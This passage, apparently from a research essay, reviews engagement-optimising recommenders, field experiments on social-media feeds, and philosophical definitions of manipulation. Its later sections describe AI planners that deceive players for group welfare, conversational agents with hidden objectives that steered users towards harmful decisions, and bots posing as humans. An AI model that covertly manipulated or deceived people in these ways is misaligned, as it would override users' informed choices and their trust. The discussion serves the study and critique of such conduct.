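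Finally, engagement helps the company that runs the recommender make money. People who spend longer on an ad-funded service see more adverts, and subscribers who watch more may be slower to cancel. The researchers who trained the common-pool planner had no financial stake in how much the players kept. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate that engagement at Netflix would fall by 12% if the company recommended titles by popularity, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. All but one of them worked at Netflix, and the other was a paid contractor. They describe engagement and the diversity of viewing as proxies for value to the firm, and decline to make precise claims about value to users.

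A company that profits from the time users spend has less reason to look for cases in which that time doesn't benefit them. This conflict of interest doesn't by itself make engagement the wrong measure, since the company's interest would coincide with users' if they gained from every minute they spent.

### Longer games and longer sessions

Total payoff summed over rounds also rewards longer interaction, so it differs less from engagement than it seems to. Over 40 rounds, a group that looks after the common pool keeps more than ten times as much as a group that empties it immediately. The planner scores well largely by keeping the game going. An objection to engagement based only on its rewarding long interaction would therefore apply to total payoff too.

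In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, one more unwanted item raises engagement by 1 and lowers the user's welfare by W, so a planner that maximised the user's payoff net of W would end the session there. The engagement and net-payoff objectives agree only if each additional item is worth about the same positive amount, which is roughly when maximising engagement is safe.

The qualification "net of W" matters because the payoffs in most of the laboratory games don't subtract the value of the players' time. Suppose a planner could extend a game, each additional round took a minute and paid a player $0.10, and a minute of the player's time was worth $0.30. A planner that maximised money payoffs would keep the player there indefinitely, and the player would lose $0.20 a minute. Laboratory planners don't do this because researchers set the number of rounds. *The AI Economist* partly solves the problem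 by subtracting labour from each agent's utility. A designer who gave a total-payoff planner control over people's time would need to subtract the value of that time in a similar way.

The contrast is also clearer in the laboratory than in practice because the games pay known sums, so a researcher can calculate exactly what each player earned under every policy. Nobody knows how much an hour of scrolling through a feed was worth to the user. Prices don't help much, since most feeds are free. Even at Netflix, as Zielnicki and colleagues note, films cost subscribers nothing extra, so there are no price differences to show how much people value each one.

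Finding out what would have happened without a recommendation is even harder. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, give the example of someone who follows a recommendation to a restaurant across town, sits in traffic and wishes he had gone to a nearby café. They propose that a recommender should suggest a visit only if it is likely to be worth the journey, or if its expected value comes close to that of the best alternative. They tested this on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same real person.

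So a company can't simply replace engagement with total payoff and has to choose between imperfect proxies. Experiments with known payoffs can show that this choice matters, but not how much it raises or lowers welfare on a particular feed.

### The case for engagement

The simplest defence of engagement is that what people use shows what they prefer. People have other things to do, so if they keep watching, they probably like what they see, and a company that overrides their choices is claiming to know better than they do. This defence is often right. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it holds exactly when content has no moreishness and differs only in how long people want to spend on it, because longer sessions then always mean more welfare.

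What people consume is less convincing evidence of what they want when they find it hard to resist. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats, promises to learn his preferences and restocks the kitchen accordingly. If he finishes the biscuits every night and wishes he hadn't, a pantry that restocks based on consumption will order more biscuits, even if the manufacturer doesn't profit from them.

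A defender could reply that the wish is the less reliable evidence. The owner may like biscuits and only think he shouldn't, just as some people who order long films would rather see short ones. Kleinberg and colleagues don't settle this, because they define welfare by considered preference. But the defender also has to choose between two things the person wants, and choosing the impulse is no more neutral than choosing the wish. People's reports after a session seem better evidence than their plans or clicks, since by then they know what the session was like.

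A more careful defence is that companies care about the long term. A service that wastes its users' time will lose them, so a company that maximises retention over months has a reason to satisfy them. Zielnicki and colleagues write that overall engagement and diversity are known to correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention, and that increased retention should also reflect greater consumer welfare. They cite earlier research for the correlation and don't test it.

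Retention is a better proxy than clicks, because people usually think more about whether to come back tomorrow than about whether to watch one more video. A paid subscription is better evidence still, although some people forget to cancel. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return visit shows only that the user's expected welfare isn't negative. The user in the earlier table returns whether a visit is worth 10 or 1, so a company could destroy nine-tenths of the benefit without affecting retention. And if people come back out of habit, without considering whether a visit is worthwhile, they may return even when their expected welfare is negative.

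Retention also depends on the user's alternatives. With p = 0.91, the user in that table stays away. If W falls from 1 to 0.8, perhaps because friends have stopped meeting in person, a visit becomes worth about 2.9 and the user returns, although the service has not improved.

A correlation between engagement and satisfaction may also weaken once a company starts to maximise engagement. People may watch more of the existing titles that suit them, but a recommender that searches for anything that increases viewing may find other ways to do it. Aridor and colleagues make a related point in the model behind their study of 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, in which better recommendations raised total viewing. Some of the additional viewing comes from people who would otherwise have done something else and now watch a title that suits them only moderately. Average match quality can therefore rise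 or fall as viewing increases, depending on whether these viewers outweigh those who switch to a title that suits them better.

Defenders of engagement can also point out that the main alternative, asking people, has serious problems. Kleinberg and colleagues say that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observation. The people who answer may also not be typical. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users answer a survey. Half of the answers will then come from dissatisfied users, although they make up only a fifth of all users.

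These problems make surveys a poor basis for ranking every post for every user, but a company can use them to check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. If two groups of 10,000 users each rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.03. That is precise enough to detect a fall of 0.1 after a change that increased viewing. The same bias affects both groups and largely cancels out, unless the change affects who answers.

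Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two other uses for a small amount of survey data. One is to compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. In their model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if people are more likely to continue from impulse than from interest (p > q), and eventually rises if they are less likely to. The other is to ask people how much time they want to spend on the service and compare their answers with how much they do spend. The user who wants five items and views 14 sees nine unwanted ones, and this excess is a direct estimate of p/(1 − p).

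Minimising this gap would be a mistake, because people who never use the service have no unwanted use. A company could also narrow the gap by removing content that people enjoy on reflection but sometimes watch for too long. The comparison works better as a test of whether to trust engagement, and companies could combine it with field experiments that give randomly chosen users a different ranking.

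## Field experiments on feeds, engagement and well-being

Researchers can run such experiments without a social media company's cooperation by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. The extension intercepts posts before they appear on the user's screen, and can record, reorder or remove them. The volunteers keep using their own accounts.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) used a browser extension to audit Twitter's ranking. In February 2023, the extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking had chosen for each of 806 users in the United States, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that each user followed. Users then rated each tweet, in random order, on questions such as how angry its author seemed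 and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how many standard deviations the engagement feed's average rating was above or below the chronological feed's.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average tweet in the engagement feed above 68% of tweets in the chronological feed, while a difference of 0.06 would put it above only 52%. The engagement ranking also showed more partisan tweets and more that attacked the other political side, and readers felt worse about that side after reading them.

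Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that people spend more time on the service with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. So for political tweets, the ranking that increased use gave people less of what they said they wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this kind of gap between use and stated preference. But across all tweets, users slightly preferred the engagement feed, so the audit doesn't show that a chronological feed would serve them better overall.

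Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from users' stated preferences. For each user, they scored each of roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see tweets like it, then kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

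Giving each user what he asks for can therefore leave a group as divided as before. Someone may sincerely want to read attacks on his opponents, and his answer doesn't measure how they fare. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side.

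The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed, since people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Feelings right after reading a tweet may fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment that Guess and colleagues ran around the 2020 US election, in which Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms had no significant effect on polarisation over up to three months.

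### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested changes to people's feeds in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. Science published the study in 2025. The researchers used a language model to count how many of eight attitudes each political post expressed, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up 10.6% of the average feed.

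After three days without changes, the extension moved these hostile posts far down the feeds of some participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. For others it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. A week later, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Each difference is about as large as the average change in these feelings over three years in the United States.

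Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, so either true effect could be close to zero. Surprisingly, a 23% increase in exposure had about as large an estimated effect as a 91% reduction. The inserted posts came from other participants' feeds and may have been more striking than the ones X would have shown, but the intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably in size.

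In short surveys inside the feed, participants reported feeling about 5 points less angry, on a 100-point scale, when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions, so these effects probably didn't last.

The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time on X, number of visits, or rates of liking and reposting, although the differences pointed towards lower engagement among participants shown fewer hostile posts. ScienceBlog, describing the published version, reports that these participants spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but reacted at slightly higher rates to those they saw. The Decoder also reports less time and fewer likes. Showing fewer hostile posts therefore probably reduced engagement, but by so little that a study of this size could barely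 detect it.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

One week may be too short for people to get used to a new feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran an experiment for six months around the US presidential election of 2024, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants kept their ordinary feeds or received one of five alternatives:

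- The first moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
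- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

The researchers had planned to pool the five rankings and compare them with the ordinary feeds:

| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own and other party (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Trust in other people (100-point scale) | +1.7 points |
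| Index of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

The reduction in hostility is small and only just significant at the 5% level, in a study with ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would have been a 40% chance of at least one result significant at that level. But the estimates for all five rankings were reductions, and the effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found, so it is probably real. Only 3,739 participants completed the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropping out depended on the ranking.

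The changes in time are tiny. Piccardi and colleagues' participants spent an average of 43.8 minutes a day on X, and 0.32 minutes is less than 1% of that. Still, the increase suggests that X's own ranking had not already maximised time on the site. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume a platform must give up engagement to improve social outcomes. But X may have been maximising something else, such as advertising revenue or use on phones, which the new rankings could have reduced without the extension recording it.

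Participants also reported worse experiences, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The index of experiences covers meaningful connections, useful things learned, upsetting events and content that seemed bad for the world. The second ranking lowered hostility between parties about as much as the added news did (0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations) without making experiences significantly worse, so a designer who cared about both outcomes would have reason to prefer it. The first two rankings did not differ significantly, however, so there is no clear evidence that moving insults down added anything to moving constructive posts up.

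The lack of an effect on well-being is only weak evidence that feeds don't affect it. Because the extension worked only on computers and most social media use is on phones, many participants will have kept seeing ordinary feeds for part of the day.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A browser extension reorders posts after the company's recommender has chosen them. If the company intervenes through the recommender, people's reactions become new training data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a 2022 experiment in which this feedback seems to have reversed the intended effect (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*).

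One of China's largest short-video services wanted to reduce late-night use. It had 28 celebrities record short clips in which they told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For one week, the service gave these clips a bonus in its ranking between 1 and 5 in the morning, for a randomly chosen 10% of users:

score = usual score + *b*

The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear, and it stopped applying to a user after the first reminder appeared. Each user therefore saw at most one boosted reminder, on a service that recommends about 400 videos a day.

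The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who weren't. In the eligible group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the eligible group and total use was 2.18% higher, or a little over two minutes a day for someone who averages 1.8 hours. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for another six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

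Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. The reminders gave it evidence of their interest, and its recommendations changed after the campaign had ended. Games, anime and sports gained a larger share of recommendations, while books, cars and current affairs lost some. Categories generally gained more if celebrity fans had tended to see them before the experiment. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, didn't change, and neither did use among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

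Random assignment makes the increase in use convincing. The explanation is less certain because the researchers used the recommender's recommendations to infer what it had learned. After the campaign, the share of games rose by 3.9%, while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%, which is strange if the recommender had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The explanation also predicts that the recommender would learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant.

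Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured use, not welfare. If the recommendations improved, users may have enjoyed some of the additional viewing. But the service wanted to reduce late-night use because of concerns about lost sleep, and by that standard the campaign failed. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed the weeks of additional use that followed. The laboratory planners described earlier could not have had this effect during their final tests because they had stopped learning by then.

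### Leaving alone and leaving together

Paying people to leave a platform for a while shows more directly how it affects them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users in the United States to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users reported slightly higher well-being (about 0.09 standard deviations) than those who stayed. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views, and they used Facebook less after the experiment.

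In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues analysed two larger experiments from 2020, one on each platform. Some participants deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before that year's presidential election, and others for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved more in the six-week group than in the one-week group, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, either improvement would be about 0.1 points.

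Each participant's friends stayed on the platform, which can put someone who leaves at a disadvantage. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in experiments with college students who used TikTok or Instagram. Researchers usually value a platform by how much someone must be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. That amount includes the harm of being left out, which exists only because others use the platform. The study therefore also measured the platform's value to students after accounting for its effect on people who don't use it. The experiments were incentivised, so answers could have real financial consequences.

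Both platforms raised welfare on the usual measure but lowered it when the measure included the effect on non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues write in their 2023 working paper that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

A table with invented payoffs for one student shows how both findings can be true:

| | Everyone else uses the platform | Nobody else uses it |
|---|---|---|
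| **Student uses it** | −10 | −5 |
| **Student doesn't use it** | −40 | 0 |

If everyone else uses the platform, a student's payoff falls from −10 to −40 if she quits alone, so she must receive at least 30 to quit. By the usual measure, the platform is therefore worth 30 per student, or 30,000 in a college of 1,000. But if all the students quit together, each student's payoff would rise from −10 to 0. Each would pay up to 10 for that, so the platform leaves the students worse off by 10,000 in total. Engagement doesn't reveal this loss, because no student gains by quitting alone and everyone keeps using the platform.

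With these payoffs, the students are in the worse of two equilibria, as players can be in Stag Hunt. If they all left together, none of them would gain by going back. But if being the only user were worth 5 instead of −5, each would gain by returning, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only a lasting rule could keep the group off the platform. The price of leaving alone and the value of leaving together can't distinguish these cases, because neither depends on the payoff from being the only user.

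The result may be weaker for older people, whose friends are less likely to be on the same platform. Students also had to predict what life would be like if everyone around them stopped using it, something few of them can have experienced.

In the table, a student who leaves alone is much worse off, but in the deactivation experiments, people who left Facebook or Instagram alone felt slightly better. They may have expected to miss the platform more than they did. In the 2020 study, people valued Facebook less after four weeks away. Alternatively, mood surveys may not register a missed invitation or piece of news. Researchers could investigate this by having some people leave alone and others leave with their friends, then asking both groups how they felt and what they would pay to avoid doing it again.

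### Changing the feed for everyone

The feed and deactivation experiments randomised individuals, so a participant's friends mostly saw their usual feeds and posted what they would have posted anyway. The results estimate what happens to one person when only that person's feed changes. Changing everyone's feed could have a larger or smaller effect.

Suppose a new ranking lowers a person's hostility directly by 0.03 standard deviations, and each person's hostility also falls by *k* times the average fall among the people they follow. If only one person gets the new ranking, the effect is 0.03. If everyone does, the total effect *x* satisfies *x* = 0.03 + *kx*, so

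*x* = 0.03/(1 − *k*).

With *k* = 0.5, the effect doubles to 0.06. *k* could be negative if popular accounts respond to losing attention by posting something more provocative. With *k* = −0.5, the effect shrinks to 0.02.

Stray and colleagues expect the effect to grow. They cite evidence that less polarised users share less polarising content, and argue that journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive posts. This is plausible, but creators could also learn to write posts that only look constructive to a classifier. The company's recommender would also learn from the changed behaviour, and the sleep campaign suggests that this can work against the purpose of a change.

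Testing this would mean randomising whole communities, which takes far more people than randomising individuals to detect an effect of the same size. A comparison of individuals needs about 17,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations at the 5% level. If researchers instead randomise schools with 100 pupils each, and 2% of the variation in hostility is between schools, each group must be 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98 times as large, or about 520 schools. If the effect is 0.06 standard deviations because pupils influence one another, about 130 schools per group would be enough.

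Pupils also follow accounts outside their school, so even this experiment would miss part of the effect. Six months was enough to measure small changes in political hostility, but this experiment would have to run for several years to find out whether a different feed affects people's friendships or health. Researchers could survey people for that long without a company's help, but they would need its cooperation to change the feeds on everyone's phones.

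## What makes an intervention manipulative

An experiment can show that an intervention made people cooperate more or feel less hostile without showing that it influenced them in an acceptable way. Calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism of how it works, but philosophers disagree about what deserves that criticism. The question matters for planners because training can produce ways of influencing people that no designer chose or foresaw.

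### Incentives, persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

Suppose a designer wants a player to return more units to a common pool. Paying her for each unit would change her incentives. Showing her that the pool is about to run out would be persuasion, since it gives her a reason she can examine and reject. Threatening to take everything she owns would be coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. Telling her falsely that the others returned everything would be deception, an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Entering a high number of units on her screen as a default she can change would be a nudge, which changes how options are presented without removing any or altering their payoffs.

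Manipulation overlaps with deception and nudging. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat deception as one kind of manipulation, and so do Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Other kinds don't require a false statement. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. Some nudges are also manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people make informed choices, but they think putting healthy food at eye level may be, because it works through a bias that customers don't notice.

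A network planner has to suggest links in some order, but this doesn't justify an order that exploits people's habit of accepting whatever comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of a crowded train to answer a common defence of nudges, that options have to appear in some order, so a designer may as well choose a helpful one. Passengers on the train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

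### Bypassing reason and exploiting weaknesses

One definition is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as many people imagine subliminal messages do. Taken literally, this is too narrow, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip or an exaggerated sales pitch has usually thought about it. If the definition covers every influence other than rational argument, it is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview.

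Several philosophers hold that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing it. They have to explain what counts as reasoning well. For example, a player who contributes out of guilt may be reasoning badly about her own payoff but well about what she owes the others.

The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The second category includes emotional blackmail, which needn't involve deception. But it isn't always clear what counts as a weakness. Truthfully telling a generous player that someone else has run out of money relies on her generosity, which few people would call a weakness. Waiting to tell her until late at night, when she is too tired to refuse, exploits her tiredness, which is a weakness.

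### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and colleagues argue that people can't take a covert influence into account when they decide, as they can a known one. A psychiatrist's advert on a health website is therefore unobjectionable, but the same advert is manipulative if a company shows it to people it suspects are depressed, at the times of day when it thinks they feel worst.

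The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that some manipulation is open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt or guilt others are probably trying to hide their strategy and failing. That may be true of some guilt trips, but nagging works because the parent knows how to make it stop. Secrecy therefore seems better treated as a warning sign of manipulation than as a requirement for it.

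A related view is that manipulation requires a hidden purpose, though the influence itself can be visible. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user doesn't know about. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful decisions, even when the agents weren't told which tactics to use. Participants could read all the messages but didn't know their purpose.

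### Four criteria for learned systems

Definitions that require an intention are hard to apply to a neural network. Carroll and colleagues instead describe four criteria that a definition might use, without claiming that manipulation must meet all of them:

- Incentive: the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
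- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what he or she does, believes or wants.
- Harm: the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

Incentive here means the planner's reward, not the payments or fines that players face. Any planner whose reward depends on what people do has an incentive to influence them, so having one doesn't distinguish manipulative planners from others. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program for teaching mathematics would be useless without an incentive to change what pupils believe.

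Requiring intent excludes accidents, such as a harmful action that a system tries once while exploring at random. One possible test for intent is to change an action's effects and see whether the system changes its behaviour. For example, researchers could retrain a common-pool planner on virtual players who return less to the pool after being excluded. If the planner stops excluding them, that suggests the original planner used exclusion because of its effect on how much players returned. But there is no agreed test, and the parts of a network that predict people's reactions may be hard to identify.

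The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation as influence that disregards whether the method gives people reasons to act. A planner trained only on outcomes fits this definition because its objective doesn't cover how it obtains its reward. But the definition may be too broad, because it would also count such a planner's announcement of a fine as manipulation. A more practical proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is to ask whether the designer took enough care to prevent manipulative methods.

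Manipulation can also be defined without reference to intent. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) counts an influence as manipulative if it distorts, withholds or structures information in ways that undermine informed decisions. The paper tests language models in six settings, including a public goods game with six players. In that game it measures manipulation by the share of tokens that players didn't contribute, which doesn't fit the definition well. A model that announced it would contribute nothing, and then did so, would get the highest possible score without misleading anyone.

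The criteria of covertness and harm also need to be made more specific. People may be unaware of a planner's rule, how it was trained, or that it exists, and Carroll and colleagues leave open which of these matters for covertness. Harm has to be judged against an alternative. A player whom the common-pool planner excludes for three rounds is worse off than if it had included him, but may still be better off than under equal shares, which usually exhausted the pool.

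### Five interventions

The definitions give different answers for interventions like these:

- A planner fines anyone who returns less than half of their units, and players know this before the game starts.
- A planner gives a player nothing for three rounds because he returned too little, but nobody explains the rule.
- A network planner suggests that a cooperator link to a defector. She can refuse, but doesn't know that the purpose is to make the defector cooperate.
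- A bot plays as a group member and claims to be a person.
- A planner tells players that a shared pool holds less than it does, so that they return more.

| | Bypasses reasoning | Deceives or exploits a weakness | Hidden | Leaves the person worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced fine | No | No | No | If she pays it |
| Unexplained exclusion | Partly | Possibly | The rule is | During those rounds |
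| Link suggestion | No | Possibly | The purpose is | If the defector never changes |
| Bot posing as a person | No | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| False pool size | No | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

The fine is manipulative only if manipulation includes all pressure short of coercion. That definition seems too broad, since it would make every parking fine manipulative. A fine so large that paying it isn't an acceptable option is coercive, and may be wrong for that reason.

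Exclusion is harder to classify. An excluded player can see that he gets nothing and may guess why. But if he only learns that returning units brings more units, the planner is conditioning him, which is a standard example of bypassing reason. If he knows the rule, he can return the same number of units because he understands what will happen. Explaining the rule can therefore make the exclusion less manipulative without changing any payoff.

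The hidden-influence definition doesn't clearly settle whether the link suggestion is manipulative, because the suggestion is visible and only its purpose is hidden. In McKee and colleagues' game, a cooperator loses 0.05 a round on a link to a defector. If he starts cooperating after four rounds, she needs four more to recover her loss. She might accept this to help the group, but she can't make that choice if she thinks the suggestion is for her own benefit. Being able to refuse the suggestion protects her from coercion, but she can still be misled about its purpose.

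The bot and the false report deceive people, so they are manipulative on most definitions. If manipulation literally meant bypassing people's reasoning, neither would count, since the players may reason well from a false belief. This is a good reason to reject that definition. A definition that required people to end up worse off could also exclude both, because the players may earn more.

### The argument from group welfare

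If manipulation has to harm people, a designer might argue that a planner trained to raise group welfare can't be manipulative:

1. An influence is manipulative only if it harms the person it influences.
2. An intervention that raises group welfare doesn't harm any member of the group.
3. Therefore, an intervention that raises group welfare isn't manipulative.

The first premise is false when someone deceives people for their own good. Suppose a planner hands out 100 units from a pool of 200 each round and tells the players that the pool is now empty. Returned units grow by 40%, as in Koster and colleagues' game. The players believe the planner and return 72 units, which grow to about 100 and refill the pool. They keep the other 28 units each round, or 1,120 over 40 rounds. They have no reason to suspect a lie, because they receive about 100 units in the next round, just as they would if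 the pool had really been empty.

Suppose the players would have returned only 40 of every 100 units they received if they had known about the hidden units. The pool would have run down, and they would have kept about 270 units in total. The lie therefore makes everyone richer, but it is still a clear case of manipulation because the planner controls the players' choices by controlling what they believe.

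A defender of the argument from group welfare could say that the lie does harm the players, because it damages their decision-making. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always harms autonomy in this way, even when it helps people reach their own goals. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues instead that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. But even if Susser and colleagues are right, the argument fails. Counting damage to decision-making as harm saves the first premise but makes the second false, since higher payoffs don't show that people's decisions were free of interference.

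The second premise also fails when the planner sacrifices one member for the rest. Suppose it lies only to the fourth player, who then returns almost everything she gets. Payoffs change from 20 units each to 30, 30, 30 and 5, so the total rises from 80 to 95 while she loses 15. A planner with a maximin objective would not tell this lie, because it reduces the lowest payoff. But it could still tell the lie that made everyone richer, as could a planner using any other welfare rule that favours raising everyone's payoff. Choosing a fairer welfare rule therefore can't rule out all manipulation.

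A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can accept that both lies are manipulative and still ask whether they are wrong. Most people would accept tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Susser and colleagues also allow that a benefit can outweigh the harm to autonomy, though they expect such cases to be rare. This is a better argument than the one from group welfare, but it only supports the claim that manipulation can be justified, so a beneficial intervention can still be manipulative.

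The designer has to compare the lie with honest alternatives as well as with doing nothing. If the planner openly handed out all 200 units and the players returned just enough to refill the pool, they would keep about twice as much as under the lie. But honest explanation doesn't always work. Koster and colleagues told some groups how to sustain the pool, and those groups' total payoffs still fell from one game to the next.

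Deception also does harm that a simulation may leave out. Players may stop believing true reports once they discover a lie, and until they discover it, they can't correct the planner if its estimate of what is good for them is wrong. So even a consequentialist who gives autonomy no value of its own has reason to avoid deception in most cases.

### Cooperation with bots that pass as people

A transparent system may get less cooperation than one that deceives people. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested this with 698 people from the United States and Canada, who each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner. The researchers varied both who the partner was and what participants heard about the partner:

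| | Told that the partner was human | Told that the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| Partner was a bot | 160 participants | 188 participants |

The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional defections and punishes prolonged ones. Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, regardless of what they had heard about their partner. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while cooperation with the bot stayed steady.

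Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The difference wasn't significant in the first round but was in the second and third, even after accounting for what the partner had done so far. A bot that passed as a person got more cooperation than a real person did. When participants knew it was a bot, it lost this advantage and at first did worse than a person. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

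Prejudice against bots may not explain the whole effect. S++ lowers its target payoff when its partner defects, and then becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Participants who expected little from a bot may therefore have made it less cooperative, which would have given them a further reason to defect.

The experiment also compared true information about the partner with false information. Participants who didn't know they were playing with a bot had been told they were playing with a person. The result could have been different if participants had been told nothing about their partner's identity, or if everyone had been warned that some partners might be bots.

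In earlier experiments with an extended version of the algorithm, players could send each other messages before each round. The experiments included 220 participants and 472 games. In the final set of games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm. The algorithm usually did what it had proposed, whereas many people broke their promises. This suggests that communication can raise cooperation without lying. However, the interface hid who the partner was, so the result doesn't show that messages would work as well if people knew their partner was a bot.

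Disclosure may also matter less when a bot offers practical help. In Shirado and Christakis' network experiment, offers to break links with defectors still worked when people knew they came from bots. Disclosure therefore won't necessarily lower cooperation by ten points in every system.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues observe that people can't consent to this kind of deception case by case, because asking them would reveal the bot. They suggest that people might agree in advance to a general policy, and compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen. Unlike a jury, which knows what the screen hides, participants in the experiment were not warned that anything was being hidden. Brent Mittelstadt, quoted on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), favours a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

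### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

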